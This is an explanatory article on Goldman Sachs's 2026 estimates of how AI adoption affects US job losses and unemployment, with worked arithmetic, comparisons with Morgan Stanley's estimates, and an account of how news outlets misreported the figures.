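# Goldman Sachs's 2026 warning that AI adoption could raise US unemployment

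## What Goldman Sachs said in February 2026

Goldman Sachs is a New York investment bank whose economists publish forecasts of growth, inflation and employment. On 24 February 2026 one of them, Pierfrancesco Mei, wrote in a research note that artificial intelligence was already removing jobs from some US industries. Mei called the losses "visible but moderate" and expected the US unemployment rate to rise from 4.3% to 4.5% by the end of the year, partly because of AI. If employers took up the technology faster than the bank assumed, the rate could go up by as much as 0.3 percentage points more. (A percentage point is the unit for a change in a rate: from 4.3% to 4.5% is 0.2 percentage points.)

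In August 2025, Goldman's economists estimated that unemployment could rise by about half a percentage point as AI adoption spread. *Goldman* (2025), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, called that figure "neither insignificant nor catastrophic". By February 2026, Goldman was also giving figures for 2025 and 2026. These are easy to misread without knowing how the United States measures employment.

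### Counting people and counting jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal agency, runs two monthly surveys. For the household survey, interviewers ask people in some 60,000 homes whether they have a job and, if not, whether they have been looking for one. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job.

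People who stop looking for work leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding a job. In June 2026 it dipped to 4.2%, mostly because 507,000 people had stopped looking, according to the Miami Herald.

The employer survey measures payroll employment, the number of jobs on employers' books in each industry. It counts someone with two jobs twice and leaves out the self-employed. Goldman's monthly job-loss figures count jobs, while its year-end forecast is about people, and there is no fixed ratio between the two. If a copywriter's job is cut and the copywriter joins another firm two weeks later, or retires, the old industry has one job fewer but there is no lasting rise in unemployment.

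A net job loss is the number of jobs lost in a group minus the number gained. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, according to the Miami Herald, so the net change is small compared with either number. A net loss can also happen without layoffs. For example, if ten people quit or retire from a call centre and the company hires only seven replacements, the call centre has lost three jobs.

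Goldman's work also distinguishes AI exposure from displacement. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's or industry's work AI could technically do or assist with. It covers both substitution, where AI does the work in place of a worker, and augmentation, where AI makes a worker more productive but doesn't replace them. Displacement is a worker's loss of a job because technology has taken over its work, whether or not the worker soon finds another. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), an article of 18 March, estimates that AI could automate tasks making up 25% of US work hours, but expects it to displace only 6–7% of workers over a ten-year transition.

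### The forecast for 2026

In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise of 0.2 percentage points means about 340,000 more unemployed people. Mei did not attribute all of that rise to AI. In the Goldman Sachs article in March, Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, attributed the slowdown in job growth since the second half of 2025 to two other shocks: uncertainty over tariffs, which made employers less confident about hiring, and a steep fall in immigration. Briggs expected the labour market to stabilise, helped by government tax and spending policy and a sharp pick-up in economic growth in the first half of 2026. Under those conditions, unemployment would "inch up" to 4.5%.

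In its general outlook for 2026, Goldman Sachs likewise expected the unemployment rate to "stabilize" at 4.5%. The risks it listed included a weak and narrow starting point for job growth and a slow decline in job openings. So 4.5% was the bank's ordinary forecast for the economy, which included a modest contribution from AI.

The warning concerned the faster case, in which the unemployment rate would rise an extra 0.3 points to 4.8%, with roughly half a million more people unemployed than in the main forecast. Briggs made the same point in March, saying that if some job losses came early, the labour market could do worse than the bank expected and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, might cut interest rates.

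On 5 February the financial news site investingLive (2026) reported on a note by Lee Coppersmith, a strategist at Goldman. The note's base case was that AI-exposed industries would lose roughly 20,000 jobs a month in 2026, "potentially" offset by AI-related hiring elsewhere. That is about 240,000 jobs over the year. If each lost job left one more person unemployed, with no offsetting hiring, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.14 percentage points. This crude estimate is consistent with the forecast of a 0.2-point rise, which is only partly about AI.

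### Why a small forecast made news

Economists often revise their unemployment forecasts by a few tenths of a point, and few people outside finance notice. But Mei's note appeared one day after a fall in share prices that many commentators were blaming on fears of AI unemployment.

The immediate trigger was a memo from Citrini Research, the publisher of a widely read investment newsletter. The memo described a hypothetical "2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" in which US unemployment could reach double digits by mid-2028, according to FXStreet (2026). Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 1% and the Dow Jones index by 1.7% on Monday 23 February.

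It is unclear how much of this was due to the memo. IBM contributed heavily to the Dow's fall. Its shares dropped 13% after the AI company Anthropic introduced new features for Claude Code, its programming tool. Investors were also assessing changes to US tariffs, and FXStreet asked whether the sell-off had been about AI. But software shares had already been falling for weeks. Four days before Mei's note, Fortune (2026) put the losses in subscription software shares at over $2 trillion in just over two weeks. On the day of the note, the headline of Allwork.Space's *10% Unemployment by 2028?* (2026) linked Citrini's unemployment figure to a 30% drop in a software index.

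Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, wrote that the story in markets had changed within weeks from a strong economy to "We are all becoming unemployed". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, quoted the remark and added that Slok thought the new story was wrong. Given Goldman's standing, its warning about AI and unemployment was bound to get attention that week. The warning gave Citrini little support, but it was easy to take as agreement. Even Mei's faster case ended at less than half of Citrini's 10%, although the bank was looking ten months ahead and Citrini more than two years.

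### 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month

Most people learned of Goldman's view through Reuters. Its *Factbox-Companies cutting jobs as investments shift toward AI* (2026), first published on 25 February, opened with the bank's warning. It then cited an estimate by the bank's economists that AI had caused 5,000 to 10,000 net job losses a month in 2025 in the most exposed US industries.

Over twelve months that comes to between 60,000 and 120,000 jobs. If each of these left one more person unemployed, AI would have added roughly 0.04 to 0.07 percentage points to the unemployment rate, given a labour force of 170 million. The government publishes the rate to one decimal place, so an effect this small could easily be lost in rounding. The true direct effect was probably smaller, since some of the people affected will have found other work or left the labour force. But the calculation leaves out any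 knock-on effects, such as people spending less after losing a wage.

The same one-for-one assumption puts Goldman's various figures on a common scale:

| Figure | Jobs or people over the year | Percentage points of the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| AI job losses in 2025, low end | 60,000 | 0.04 |
| AI job losses in 2025, high end | 120,000 | 0.07 |
| Coppersmith's base case for 2026, before any offset | 240,000 | 0.14 |
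| Mei's forecast rise in unemployment in 2026, all causes | 340,000 | 0.2 |
| Mei's additional rise if adoption is faster | up to 510,000 | up to 0.3 |

The upper limit of Mei's faster case would require AI to put four to nine times as many people out of work as it had in 2025, in addition to the losses already in the main forecast. Nobody could rule out such a big jump in one year, given how quickly the technology was improving, but the 2025 estimate gave little reason to expect it.

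The 2025 losses look much larger when compared with job growth. *Top analyst warns the economy is figuring out how to grow* (Ma, 2026) reported that the US economy created just 181,000 jobs in all of 2025. That is about 15,000 a month, and Goldman's range for monthly AI job losses is between a third and two-thirds of that. The ratio is high mainly because job growth was so weak. Without any AI losses, the economy would still have added no more than about 300,000 jobs in 2025, or 25,000 a month, so AI could have made a weak year somewhat weaker but could not have been the main reason for the weakness.

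### What the retellings changed

Goldman's economists inferred their estimate from a model, not from a count of announced job cuts. The Reuters factbox encouraged readers to mistake it for a total by placing it directly above an alphabetical list of companies that had announced AI-linked cuts. The announced cuts do not correspond closely to the estimate. Amazon alone confirmed 16,000 corporate job cuts on 28 January, more than the top of Goldman's monthly range.

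Announced job cuts are gross figures, often worldwide and spread over years. HP planned to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs by fiscal 2028, and the 166 cuts at the Polish media group Agora don't affect US employment. AI had not necessarily taken over the work, either. Autodesk, which makes design software, was cutting about 1,000 jobs as it moved spending to its cloud platform and AI, and Meta was cutting more than 1,000 from its virtual-reality division as it shifted towards AI devices. Goldman's estimate, by contrast, can include jobs that no company announced it was cutting, such as posts that managers left empty.

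The first version of the Reuters factbox also credited Goldman with the finding that AI accounted for 7% of the layoffs planned in January. The later version correctly attributed that figure to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tallies announced cuts.

The estimate also covers only the most exposed industries. It is "net" because it subtracts job gains within those industries, but it leaves out gains elsewhere, some of which come from AI itself. By Goldman Sachs' count, construction jobs tied to building data centres had risen by 216,000 since 2022. The figure of 5,000 to 10,000 therefore does not measure AI's effect on American employment as a whole.

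The range refers to 2025, but Reuters' *Factbox* still included it in an update of 21 May 2026. By then, the bank had published a newer estimate. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), published in April, estimated that AI had lowered payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, after allowing for jobs that AI had helped to create.

Some outlets also overstated the warning. Mei had written that AI could push unemployment up "slightly", but Fine Day Radio reported that it "could significantly increase unemployment". The station said AI had caused 5,000 to 10,000 "job eliminations" a month, omitting that the figure was net.

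Within about a week of Mei's note, Ronnie Walker, a senior US economist at Goldman, published "AI-nxiety", a report on companies' fourth-quarter earnings calls. It found, as Lichtenberg reported, that companies that mentioned AI when discussing their workforce had cut job openings by 12% over the past year, compared with 8% for all companies. Across the economy, though, Walker found only a small and statistically insignificant link between AI adoption and what happened to jobs.

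The two findings are compatible, because a loss of several thousand jobs a month in a handful of industries would barely show up in such a broad comparison. The estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 therefore cannot be taken directly from the national statistics. It depends on which industries the bank's economists chose to look at, and on how many people they think those industries would have employed without AI.

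## How Goldman estimates the jobs AI has already removed

No government agency counts the jobs that AI removes. Employers tell the Bureau of Labor Statistics how many people are on the payroll, but not why the number has changed or why they left a post empty. Goldman's economists therefore pick industries or occupations in which AI can already do much of the work and estimate how many people would work there without AI. They then subtract the number who actually work there and attribute the difference to AI.

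The middle step is the hardest because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. As substitutes, the economists have used an industry's own earlier trend and what happened over the same period in places where AI can do less.

### Trends and comparisons

Suppose an industry had 300,000 jobs at the end of 2022 and had been growing by 2% a year. On that trend it would have about 318,000 jobs three years later. If it actually has 290,000, it is 28,000 jobs below trend, an average of nearly 800 a month. Only 10,000 of those jobs ever existed, and the other 18,000 were never added. The result depends heavily on the assumed trend. With growth of 1% a year instead of 2%, the shortfall would be 19,000, a third smaller.

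In a report of 19 August 2026, Goldman's economists put employment in US call centres 39% below trend, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). This figure compares employment with its trend, so it does not mean that call centres had cut 39% of their staff. The shortfall was 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany, which makes a purely American explanation less likely. But companies in all three countries could have moved call-centre work to cheaper places, and a comparison with trend cannot separate that from the effect of AI. The report also found employment sharply below trend in software publishing, advertising services and management consulting.

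The alternative is to compare industries. The August report did this for job openings and found that they had grown more slowly since the second half of 2022 in industries where AI could automate more of the work. The relationship was stronger in Germany, Australia and the United States than elsewhere.

Comparing industries with different exposure to AI removes the effect of anything that affects them all equally, but other shocks rarely affect all industries equally. Fortune (2025) reported Ronnie Walker's finding that the companies that talked most about tariffs had cut job openings disproportionately. Many of those companies are likely to be manufacturers, which are less exposed to AI than software companies. If tariffs hold back hiring in the less exposed industries, the comparison understates AI's effect. Higher interest rates could make it overstate the effect, since fast-growing technology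 companies depend on cheap finance.

### How Mei reached the February range

Goldman based its range of 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month on an analysis of industries. Sozzi (2026) reported in *Goldman Sachs warns AI-fueled layoffs could raise the unemployment rate this year* that Pierfrancesco Mei found job growth had slowed and turned negative in a few subindustries where AI was most ready for deployment. Readiness for deployment is a narrower test than exposure, because companies in a highly exposed industry may still lack a product that does the work reliably.

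The published accounts do not list Mei's subindustries, give the years used to set the trend, or explain how Mei allowed for other reasons those subindustries might have shrunk. It is also unclear why the top of the range is twice the bottom. Mei may have tried different trends or different lists of industries, or the range may reflect ordinary statistical uncertainty. A range this wide is not surprising, given how much a small change in assumed growth affected the invented industry's shortfall.

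### Peng's two scores

In April 2026 Elsie Peng, another Goldman economist, published an estimate that grouped jobs by occupation, meaning the work a person does, instead of by industry, meaning what the employer produces. A study of occupations would include a customer service representative at a bank, while a study of the call-centre industry would miss that job because it belongs to the banking industry.

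Peng also tried to separate substitution from augmentation, which earlier exposure scores had not done, by combining two scores:

- A displacement score, which the bank had used before, measures how far AI could take over an occupation's work. In an earlier assessment, Goldman Sachs named computer programmers, accountants, legal assistants and customer service representatives among the occupations at higher risk.
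- A complementarity index, which economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) developed, measures how far AI can assist with an occupation while the work still requires human judgement, creativity or social skills.

The augmentation score helps separate occupations that a method based on exposure alone could treat alike, such as customer service representatives and interior designers. Both are exposed to AI, but according to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026), interior designers do more unstructured work and often have to be at the site. AI can produce sketches and compare materials, but someone still has to walk through the building and settle disagreements about the design. Interior designers therefore get a higher augmentation score. Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors are among those with the highest substitution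 risk, while judges and construction managers are among those with the most potential for augmentation.

Augmentation creates jobs only if lower prices attract enough new clients to offset the hours saved. If AI lets a designer finish each project in 20% less time, employment rises only if the number of projects grows by more than 25%. Peng cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal raised total coal consumption because it made coal power cheaper. Whether something similar happens in interior design depends on how many more people would hire a designer at a lower price.

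Peng then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity tends to vary with others. The published descriptions don't give the exact equation, but a simple version would be:

*change in employment = a + b × substitution score + c × augmentation score + other influences*

Here *a* is the expected change in an occupation that scores zero on both measures. The coefficient *b* is negative if employment tends to be weaker where the substitution score is higher, and *c* is positive if employment tends to be stronger where the augmentation score is higher. An economist can multiply each occupation's scores by their coefficients and by the number of people in it, then add up the results for a national figure.

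The data came from federal statistics on occupations, according to Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, reported that Peng estimated substitution had removed about 25,000 jobs a month over the previous year and augmentation had added about 9,000, which gives the net loss of 16,000 in the headline. Peng's net figure subtracts more than Mei's, because it includes gains in occupations that AI helps as well as gains within the occupations or industries that AI threatens.

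The approach assumes that, without AI, employment would have changed similarly in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations, after controlling for other influences. If companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic and are now reducing their numbers, the regression could count some of that reduction as AI substitution.

### From lost jobs to unemployment

Peng estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Dividing a year of job losses by a labour force of about 170 million gives almost the same answer:

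| | Jobs a month | Jobs over 12 months | Percentage points of the labour force | Peng's effect on unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | −25,000 | −300,000 | 0.18 | +0.16 |
| Augmentation | +9,000 | +108,000 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Net | −16,000 | −192,000 | 0.11 | +0.10 |

So about nine in ten of the net jobs lost correspond to an extra unemployed person. The people who lost those jobs may still have found work during the year. A claims clerk, for example, might soon get a job at a hotel. But if the hotel would have filled that job anyway, another jobseeker misses out, and the number of unemployed people stays the same. That number falls only if employers create additional jobs or people stop looking for work, and Peng's figures imply that little of either happened.

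If additional jobs had appeared within three months on average, AI would have left about 48,000 more people unemployed at any one time. That would have raised the unemployment rate by about 0.03 percentage points, less than a third of Peng's estimate.

Longer job searches would not make up the difference. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that finding a job was taking about five weeks longer, with workers aged 35 and over worst affected. Even if 25,000 people a month each searched for five extra weeks, only about 29,000 more people would be unemployed at any one time, adding less than 0.02 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

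It is unclear whether Peng converted job losses into unemployment at close to one for one or estimated the two effects separately. If Peng converted them, the close match is an assumption and provides no evidence about whether these workers found other jobs. If Peng estimated the effects separately, the match suggests that few of these workers were finding jobs elsewhere, which would be plausible because employers were creating so few jobs overall.

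### Younger workers

Peng also compared the unemployment rates of entry-level workers (under 30) and experienced workers (aged 31 to 50). Lichtenberg reported that the gap between the two rates had widened sharply from its pre-pandemic average in the occupations most exposed to substitution.

Peng estimated that the pay gap between entry-level and experienced workers had also widened, by about 3.3 percentage points for each increase of one standard deviation in substitution exposure. If exposure scores follow a bell curve, an occupation one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84% of occupations. So if entry-level workers earned 30% less than experienced ones in an occupation with average exposure, they would earn about 33% less in one with that higher score, other things being equal. The gap can also widen because AI makes experienced workers more valuable, so the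 estimate alone does not show that employers are paying beginners less than before.

The unemployment gap is also hard to interpret. It can overstate AI's effect, because young people suffer most when companies reduce hiring for any reason. Experienced workers mostly have jobs already. The gap can also understate the effect, because federal statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never worked aren't counted under any occupation. If AI stops such graduates from getting a first job in accounting, the unemployment rate for accountants doesn't rise.

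In June the unemployment rate for young technology workers had returned to about the rate for technology workers in general, but by December it was higher again. Household survey figures for small groups are noisy, so a few months of high or low readings are weak evidence of a trend.

### The estimates after April

Goldman's AI Adoption Tracker is a recurring report on how many businesses use AI and how employment is changing. In the edition that reached the press in June, Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs estimated the net loss from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, described this as an improvement on Peng's estimate of 16,000 and attributed the improvement to data centre construction.

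That explanation is probably wrong. In *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*, a report published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 described the 11,000 as the net fall within industries that already had established uses for AI, which would not normally include data-centre construction. The arithmetic doesn't fit either, because Lichtenberg put the construction gain at about 9,000 jobs a month, and subtracting that from 16,000 would leave 7,000. (Peng's estimate of the gain from augmentation was also 9,000 a month, but it is a separate figure.) More likely, the number is lower because Dong and Briggs measured something narrower than Peng had.

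In a Goldman Sachs podcast that summer, Briggs gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, based on adding up sectors "like tech and management consulting and graphic design", where companies were already using AI tools. In October the bank used a similar comparison again and found that job growth in the most exposed industries over the previous three months was about 10,000 below its long-run trend, according to 赵 in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, also on Wallstreetcn.

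| When published, 2026 | Estimate | What it covers | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5,000–10,000 jobs a month in 2025 | Most exposed industries | June and summer, roughly |
| April | 16,000 jobs a month over the past year | Occupations, after gains from augmentation | None of the others directly |
| June | 11,000 jobs a month | Industries with established uses of AI | February and summer, roughly |
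| Summer | 10,000–15,000 jobs a month | Sectors with AI tools in use | February and June, roughly |
| October | About 10,000 below trend over three months | Most exposed industries | June, if the figure is a monthly rate |
| December | A correlation, with no number of jobs | AI adoption compared across industries | October's correlation |

The industry estimates suggest that the monthly loss was somewhat larger in mid-2026 than in 2025, but the ranges for the two periods meet at 10,000 jobs, so the increase could be small. Part of it may also come from economists counting more industries as the use of AI spreads, which can raise the total even if nothing changes in the original ones. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that by late October a Goldman memo described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services as well as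 technology.

October's figure could mean 10,000 jobs a month, which would match the June estimate, or 10,000 over the whole three months, which would be about 3,300 a month and a sharp improvement. The bank's description of the effects as still narrow but visible fits either reading.

The correlations separately measure whether employment is weaker in industries where more businesses report using AI. They are based on that reported use, not on scores for what AI could do. In July 2025 the tracker showed "no sign of a significant impact on most labor market outcomes", Fortune (2025) reported. By October 2026, industries with more AI use had higher unemployment, and the relationship was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce one so strong. The link between AI use and weaker job growth was slight and not statistically significant.

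*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in December the bank described the relationship as statistically significant for both higher unemployment and weaker job growth outside manufacturing. Goldman had looked for such a pattern in 2025 and not found it. The new result makes it harder to argue that AI's effects exist only in a few hand-picked industries. But statistical significance doesn't measure the size of an effect, and a correlation doesn't show which factor influences the other. Companies that already need to cut costs may be quicker to adopt AI.

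### Morgan Stanley's estimate

In the spring of 2026, economists at Morgan Stanley reached nearly the same figure as Peng. Like Peng, they separated jobs by exposure to AI, and concluded that AI had added at most 0.1 percentage points to the US unemployment rate, Axios reported.

Their method dealt more directly with one alternative explanation, which is that some occupations always lose more jobs than others when the economy slows. Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs* (2026) described how the economists adjusted for each occupation's usual response to the business cycle before attributing anything to AI. After this adjustment, AI's effect was limited, and they thought it might shrink further if they allowed for other shocks to the labour market.

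Morgan Stanley's economists also tested how much their results depended on the choice of exposure score. With one measure, unemployment among workers aged 22 to 27 had risen most since 2023 in highly exposed occupations, including analysts, accountants and judicial clerks. With the bank's own measures of automation, the pattern was weaker. Diego Anzoategui, one of the economists, said there might "still be some noise in the results". Peng's estimates for young workers also depend on a particular way of scoring occupations, so the same caution applies to them.

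Allwork.Space (2026), citing MarketWatch, reported that Morgan Stanley had raised its estimate from about 0.1 points in December 2025 to 0.15 by August. That is about 255,000 people in a labour force of 170 million. Allwork.Space also reported that unemployment in exposed industries was about 0.5 points higher after the economists accounted for broader economic factors. The two numbers are compatible if exposed industries make up about 30% of the labour force and AI has no effect on unemployment elsewhere.

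Morgan Stanley's estimate is close to Goldman's, but the two appear to measure different things. Peng's 0.1 points is the effect of one year of job losses. Morgan Stanley's figure appears to be AI's total contribution to the unemployment rate at a given time, and it rose by only 0.05 points between December and August. At that pace the annual increase would be about 0.08 points, slightly below Peng's. Both banks compared more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so their estimates could share the same errors. Still, an analysis that adjusted more explicitly for the business cycle did not produce a much smaller number, which is some reason to take Peng's estimate seriously.

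### Jobs that the estimates leave out

Peng thought AI's true overall effect was probably smaller than 16,000 jobs a month, because the estimate did not fully count hiring to build data centres or the jobs created when AI raises incomes and people spend more.

This is because the regression compares occupations. It can show that claims clerks are doing worse than plumbers, but not that both are doing slightly better because AI has made the country richer. A benefit shared by all occupations becomes part of *a*, the change the economist treats as unrelated to AI. Data-centre hiring is harder to classify. Electricians get this work because someone is building for AI, not because AI helps with the wiring, so their scores are a poor measure of the gain. Construction managers have a high augmentation score, so if the building boom increases their numbers, the regression may attribute jobs to augmentation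 that actually came from investment.

Goldman estimates data-centre hiring separately. In December, Dong and Briggs estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction, Lichtenberg reported. Like the job-loss figures, this is a gap between actual and expected employment rather than a count of people on building sites, and it is not directly comparable with the tracker's tally of AI-attributed layoffs.

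The figure was 212,000 in June and has since risen by about 18,000 jobs a month, more than any of Goldman's estimates of net monthly losses. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that in the second half of 2026 AI was adding more jobs through construction than it was removing, on net, from other work.

The June figure may be somewhat off. It was slightly lower than the 216,000 Goldman published in March, even though the bank thought data-centre construction was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. Revisions to the data or the method must therefore have lowered the estimate by more than those months of hiring raised it. The comparison with the rest of construction can also exaggerate the gain. If ten electricians leave house-building for a data centre, the exposed part of the industry gains ten workers and the rest loses ten, but the number of electricians at work in the country stays the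 same.

Many of the new jobs are also temporary, because construction work ends when the building is finished. The American Edge Project, a technology industry advocacy group, estimated that the data-centre boom would create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only around 697,000 permanent jobs in operations, as Lichtenberg reported. The new jobs may also go to different people. In the national total, a new job for an electrician in Louisiana offsets a copywriter's lost job in Chicago, but it does little to help the copywriter. Evan Tylenda, an analyst at Goldman, noted in a Goldman Sachs article that people who lose jobs in knowledge industries may be less suited to the work most in demand.

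Jobs created by higher incomes are even harder to find in the data. Briggs cited pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching, which employ about a million people in occupations that emerged over the past 30 years. The technology for most of this work had existed for much longer, but the occupations emerged when more people could afford the services. AI could create jobs in the same way, but only after it has made people noticeably better off. Walker had found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy in early 2026, so there was probably little of this extra demand for Peng to miss.

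Counting other omitted effects would raise the estimated losses. A payroll-based estimate for marketing or graphic design misses freelancers who have lost their clients, because a client who stops commissioning illustrations has not officially cut a job. The estimates also leave out knock-on effects, such as a restaurant needing fewer waiters after a nearby call centre closes.

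## How Goldman forecasts unemployment from productivity gains

Goldman's estimates of the jobs AI has already removed start from payrolls and occupational statistics. A forecast for the next ten years cannot start there, because most companies have barely begun to use AI in their regular work. Joseph Briggs and colleagues start instead from what AI could do, and reach unemployment in four steps:

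1. AI could automate tasks that take up 25% of US work hours.
2. Once companies have fully adopted it, workers will produce about 15% more per hour.
3. Judging by earlier technologies, a productivity gain of that size will displace a certain share of workers. The bank put this at 6–7% until the spring of 2026 and has put it at about 9% since June.
4. Displaced workers spend some time unemployed before they find new work, which raises the unemployment rate for a while.

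### From tasks to productivity

The first two numbers come from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published in March 2023. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations. They judged that AI could take on 13 of its 39 types of work activity, such as processing information and scheduling work. O*NET also rates difficulty from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage tasks up to level 4. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a level 4 task, while analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is level 6. They ruled out occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical work.

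Goldman then calculated, for each occupation, the share of the work that AI could do, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. The average across the US economy was 25%, with 46% in office and administrative support and 6% in construction. Other assumptions about AI's abilities gave averages from about 15% to 35%.

Few jobs consist entirely of tasks that AI can do. For illustration, the economists assumed that AI would replace workers in occupations where it could do at least half of the work, and would assist them where it could do 10–49%. This put 7% of US employment in the first group and 63% in the second, and left 30% unaffected. The rule is crude because a difference of one percentage point, from 49% to 50%, determines whether an occupation keeps all its workers or loses them all.

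To get from the 25% to the 15% gain in productivity, Hatzius and colleagues added up the labour costs that employers save on displaced workers, the extra output of the workers who stay, and the output of displaced workers in their next, slightly less productive jobs. For the workers who stay, they relied on academic studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where productivity had typically grown 2–3 percentage points a year faster. The total came to about 1.5 points a year for ten years, which would double the recent rate of productivity growth. The electric motor and the personal computer each led to a boost of about that size.

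The later figure of 15% presumably comes from adding up ten years at 1.5 points a year. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) describes it as the rise in the level of productivity once companies have fully adopted generative AI. Most of the gain doesn't depend on anyone losing a job, since the 2023 estimate would still have been 1.2 points a year with no displacement.

Oxford Economics' *AI dystopia isn’t just around the corner* (2026) puts the productivity gain at around 3% over the next decade, a fifth of Goldman's figure. A year after Goldman's first report, Briggs said in the bank's *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that Goldman's forecasts assumed no boost before 2027. About 5% of companies used generative AI in regular production at the time, and the share was 9.3% in the summer of 2025. 赵 reported that 23% of US businesses used AI in at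 least some of their regular work by October 2026, though the surveys may not have asked the same question. Goldman thought most of the productivity gain was still to come.

### What earlier technologies did to jobs

How many jobs a productivity gain eliminates depends largely on how fast demand grows, as with the interior designers, and on how quickly people change jobs. Goldman estimates the combined effect from history.

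In August 2025 Briggs and Sarah Dong wrote that each percentage point of technology-driven productivity growth had typically raised the US unemployment rate by 0.3 points, and that the effect disappeared after two years. In October 2026 Briggs gave a range of 0.3 to 0.4 points, based on two methods that Zhao described, both of which gave that range. One is a model of the whole economy. The other compares industries by their total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used. It adjusts for how hard companies are using their workers and machines, because a factory that adds shifts in a boom could otherwise look as if it had better technology.

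If AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity, multiplying by 0.3 to 0.4 gives 0.45 to 0.6 points of extra unemployment, close to Goldman's forecasts of 0.5 points in August 2025 and 0.6 points in January 2026. The bank may not have calculated them this way. The effect of one year's gain lasts into the next, so ten years of steady gains should raise unemployment by more than a single year's gain. If half of the effect remained in the second year, the total increase would be about 0.7 to 0.9 points.

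The share of workers displaced is harder to reproduce. Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, quoted Briggs and Dong as writing in January that the 15% productivity gain and the "historical relationship" between productivity and job loss implied that 6–7% of jobs would be lost. That requires each 1% gain in productivity to displace 0.40–0.47% of workers. But multiplying the published unemployment ratio by 15 gives only 4.5–6%, so the economists must have used another ratio or made a further adjustment.

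In August 2025, five months earlier, Goldman had explained the same 6–7% displacement figure differently. It was then a baseline assumption, supported by a review of more than 800 occupations that considered how repetitive the tasks were, how much an AI error would matter, and how the value of the tasks compared with wages. The rule of thumb from 2023 had already produced 7%. The near agreement of the three methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because the 15% in January's calculation appears to come from an estimate that already assumed 7% displacement.

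The economists did not treat the figure as precise, and their estimates ranged from 3% to 14% under other assumptions. They also calculated that only 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if companies spread the existing uses of AI across the whole economy and cut jobs in proportion to the time saved. More than half of the forecast displacement therefore depends on uses that were not yet established in mid-2025.

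### How long displaced workers are out of work

Displacement and unemployment are connected by time. A hospital that admits ten patients a day, each of whom stays for three days, has about 30 patients at any one moment. Unemployment works the same way:

*extra unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced per year × average time out of work, in years*

This calculation is a reconstruction from Goldman's published figures, not the bank's own working. Displacing 6.5% of workers over ten years is 0.65% a year, or about 1.1 million people in a labour force of 170 million. Goldman expected this to raise the unemployment rate by 0.6 points, or about 1 million people. For both to be true, the average displaced worker must be out of work for about 0.9 years (0.6 ÷ 0.65).

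The 0.9 years, or about eleven months, is an average over everyone displaced, including people who never count as unemployed because they go straight into another job or retire. If a fifth of displaced workers do so, the rest must average nearly 14 months, which is longer than most people would expect a typical job search to take. But a displaced worker who finds a job quickly may take one that another jobseeker would have got, so the 0.9 years makes more sense as the time before the economy has one more job than it would otherwise have had.

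The pace of displacement affects unemployment more than the length of each job search. Adding the extra five weeks that Lichtenberg reported in October, about a tenth of a year, to the average search for every displaced worker would raise the unemployment rate by another 0.06 points. Halving the adoption period from ten years to five would displace 1.3% of workers a year and double the rise in the rate from 0.6 points to 1.2.

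### Why speed matters more than the total

The January 2026 note, "How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?", included scenarios worse than the main forecast. According to Faster, Please!'s *Don’t expect an AI job apocalypse*, an edition of a newsletter that favours faster economic growth, Briggs and Dong thought the rise could double to about 1.2 points if companies adopted AI faster or if it displaced more workers than past technologies had. If both happened, the peak would be around 2.4 points, or roughly four million people. The formula gives the same results if "faster" means five years and "more" means twice as many workers:

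| Scenario | Goldman's peak rise | Reconstruction, with 0.92 years out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption over about a decade | 0.6 points | 6.5% over ten years: 0.6 points |
| Faster adoption | 1.2 points | 6.5% over five years: 1.2 points |
| More displacement than in the past | 1.2 points | 13% over ten years: 1.2 points |
| Both | 2.4 points | 13% over five years: 2.4 points |

Goldman may have calculated its numbers differently, but the assumptions are plausible. A 13% displacement rate is just within the 3–14% range that the economists gave in August.

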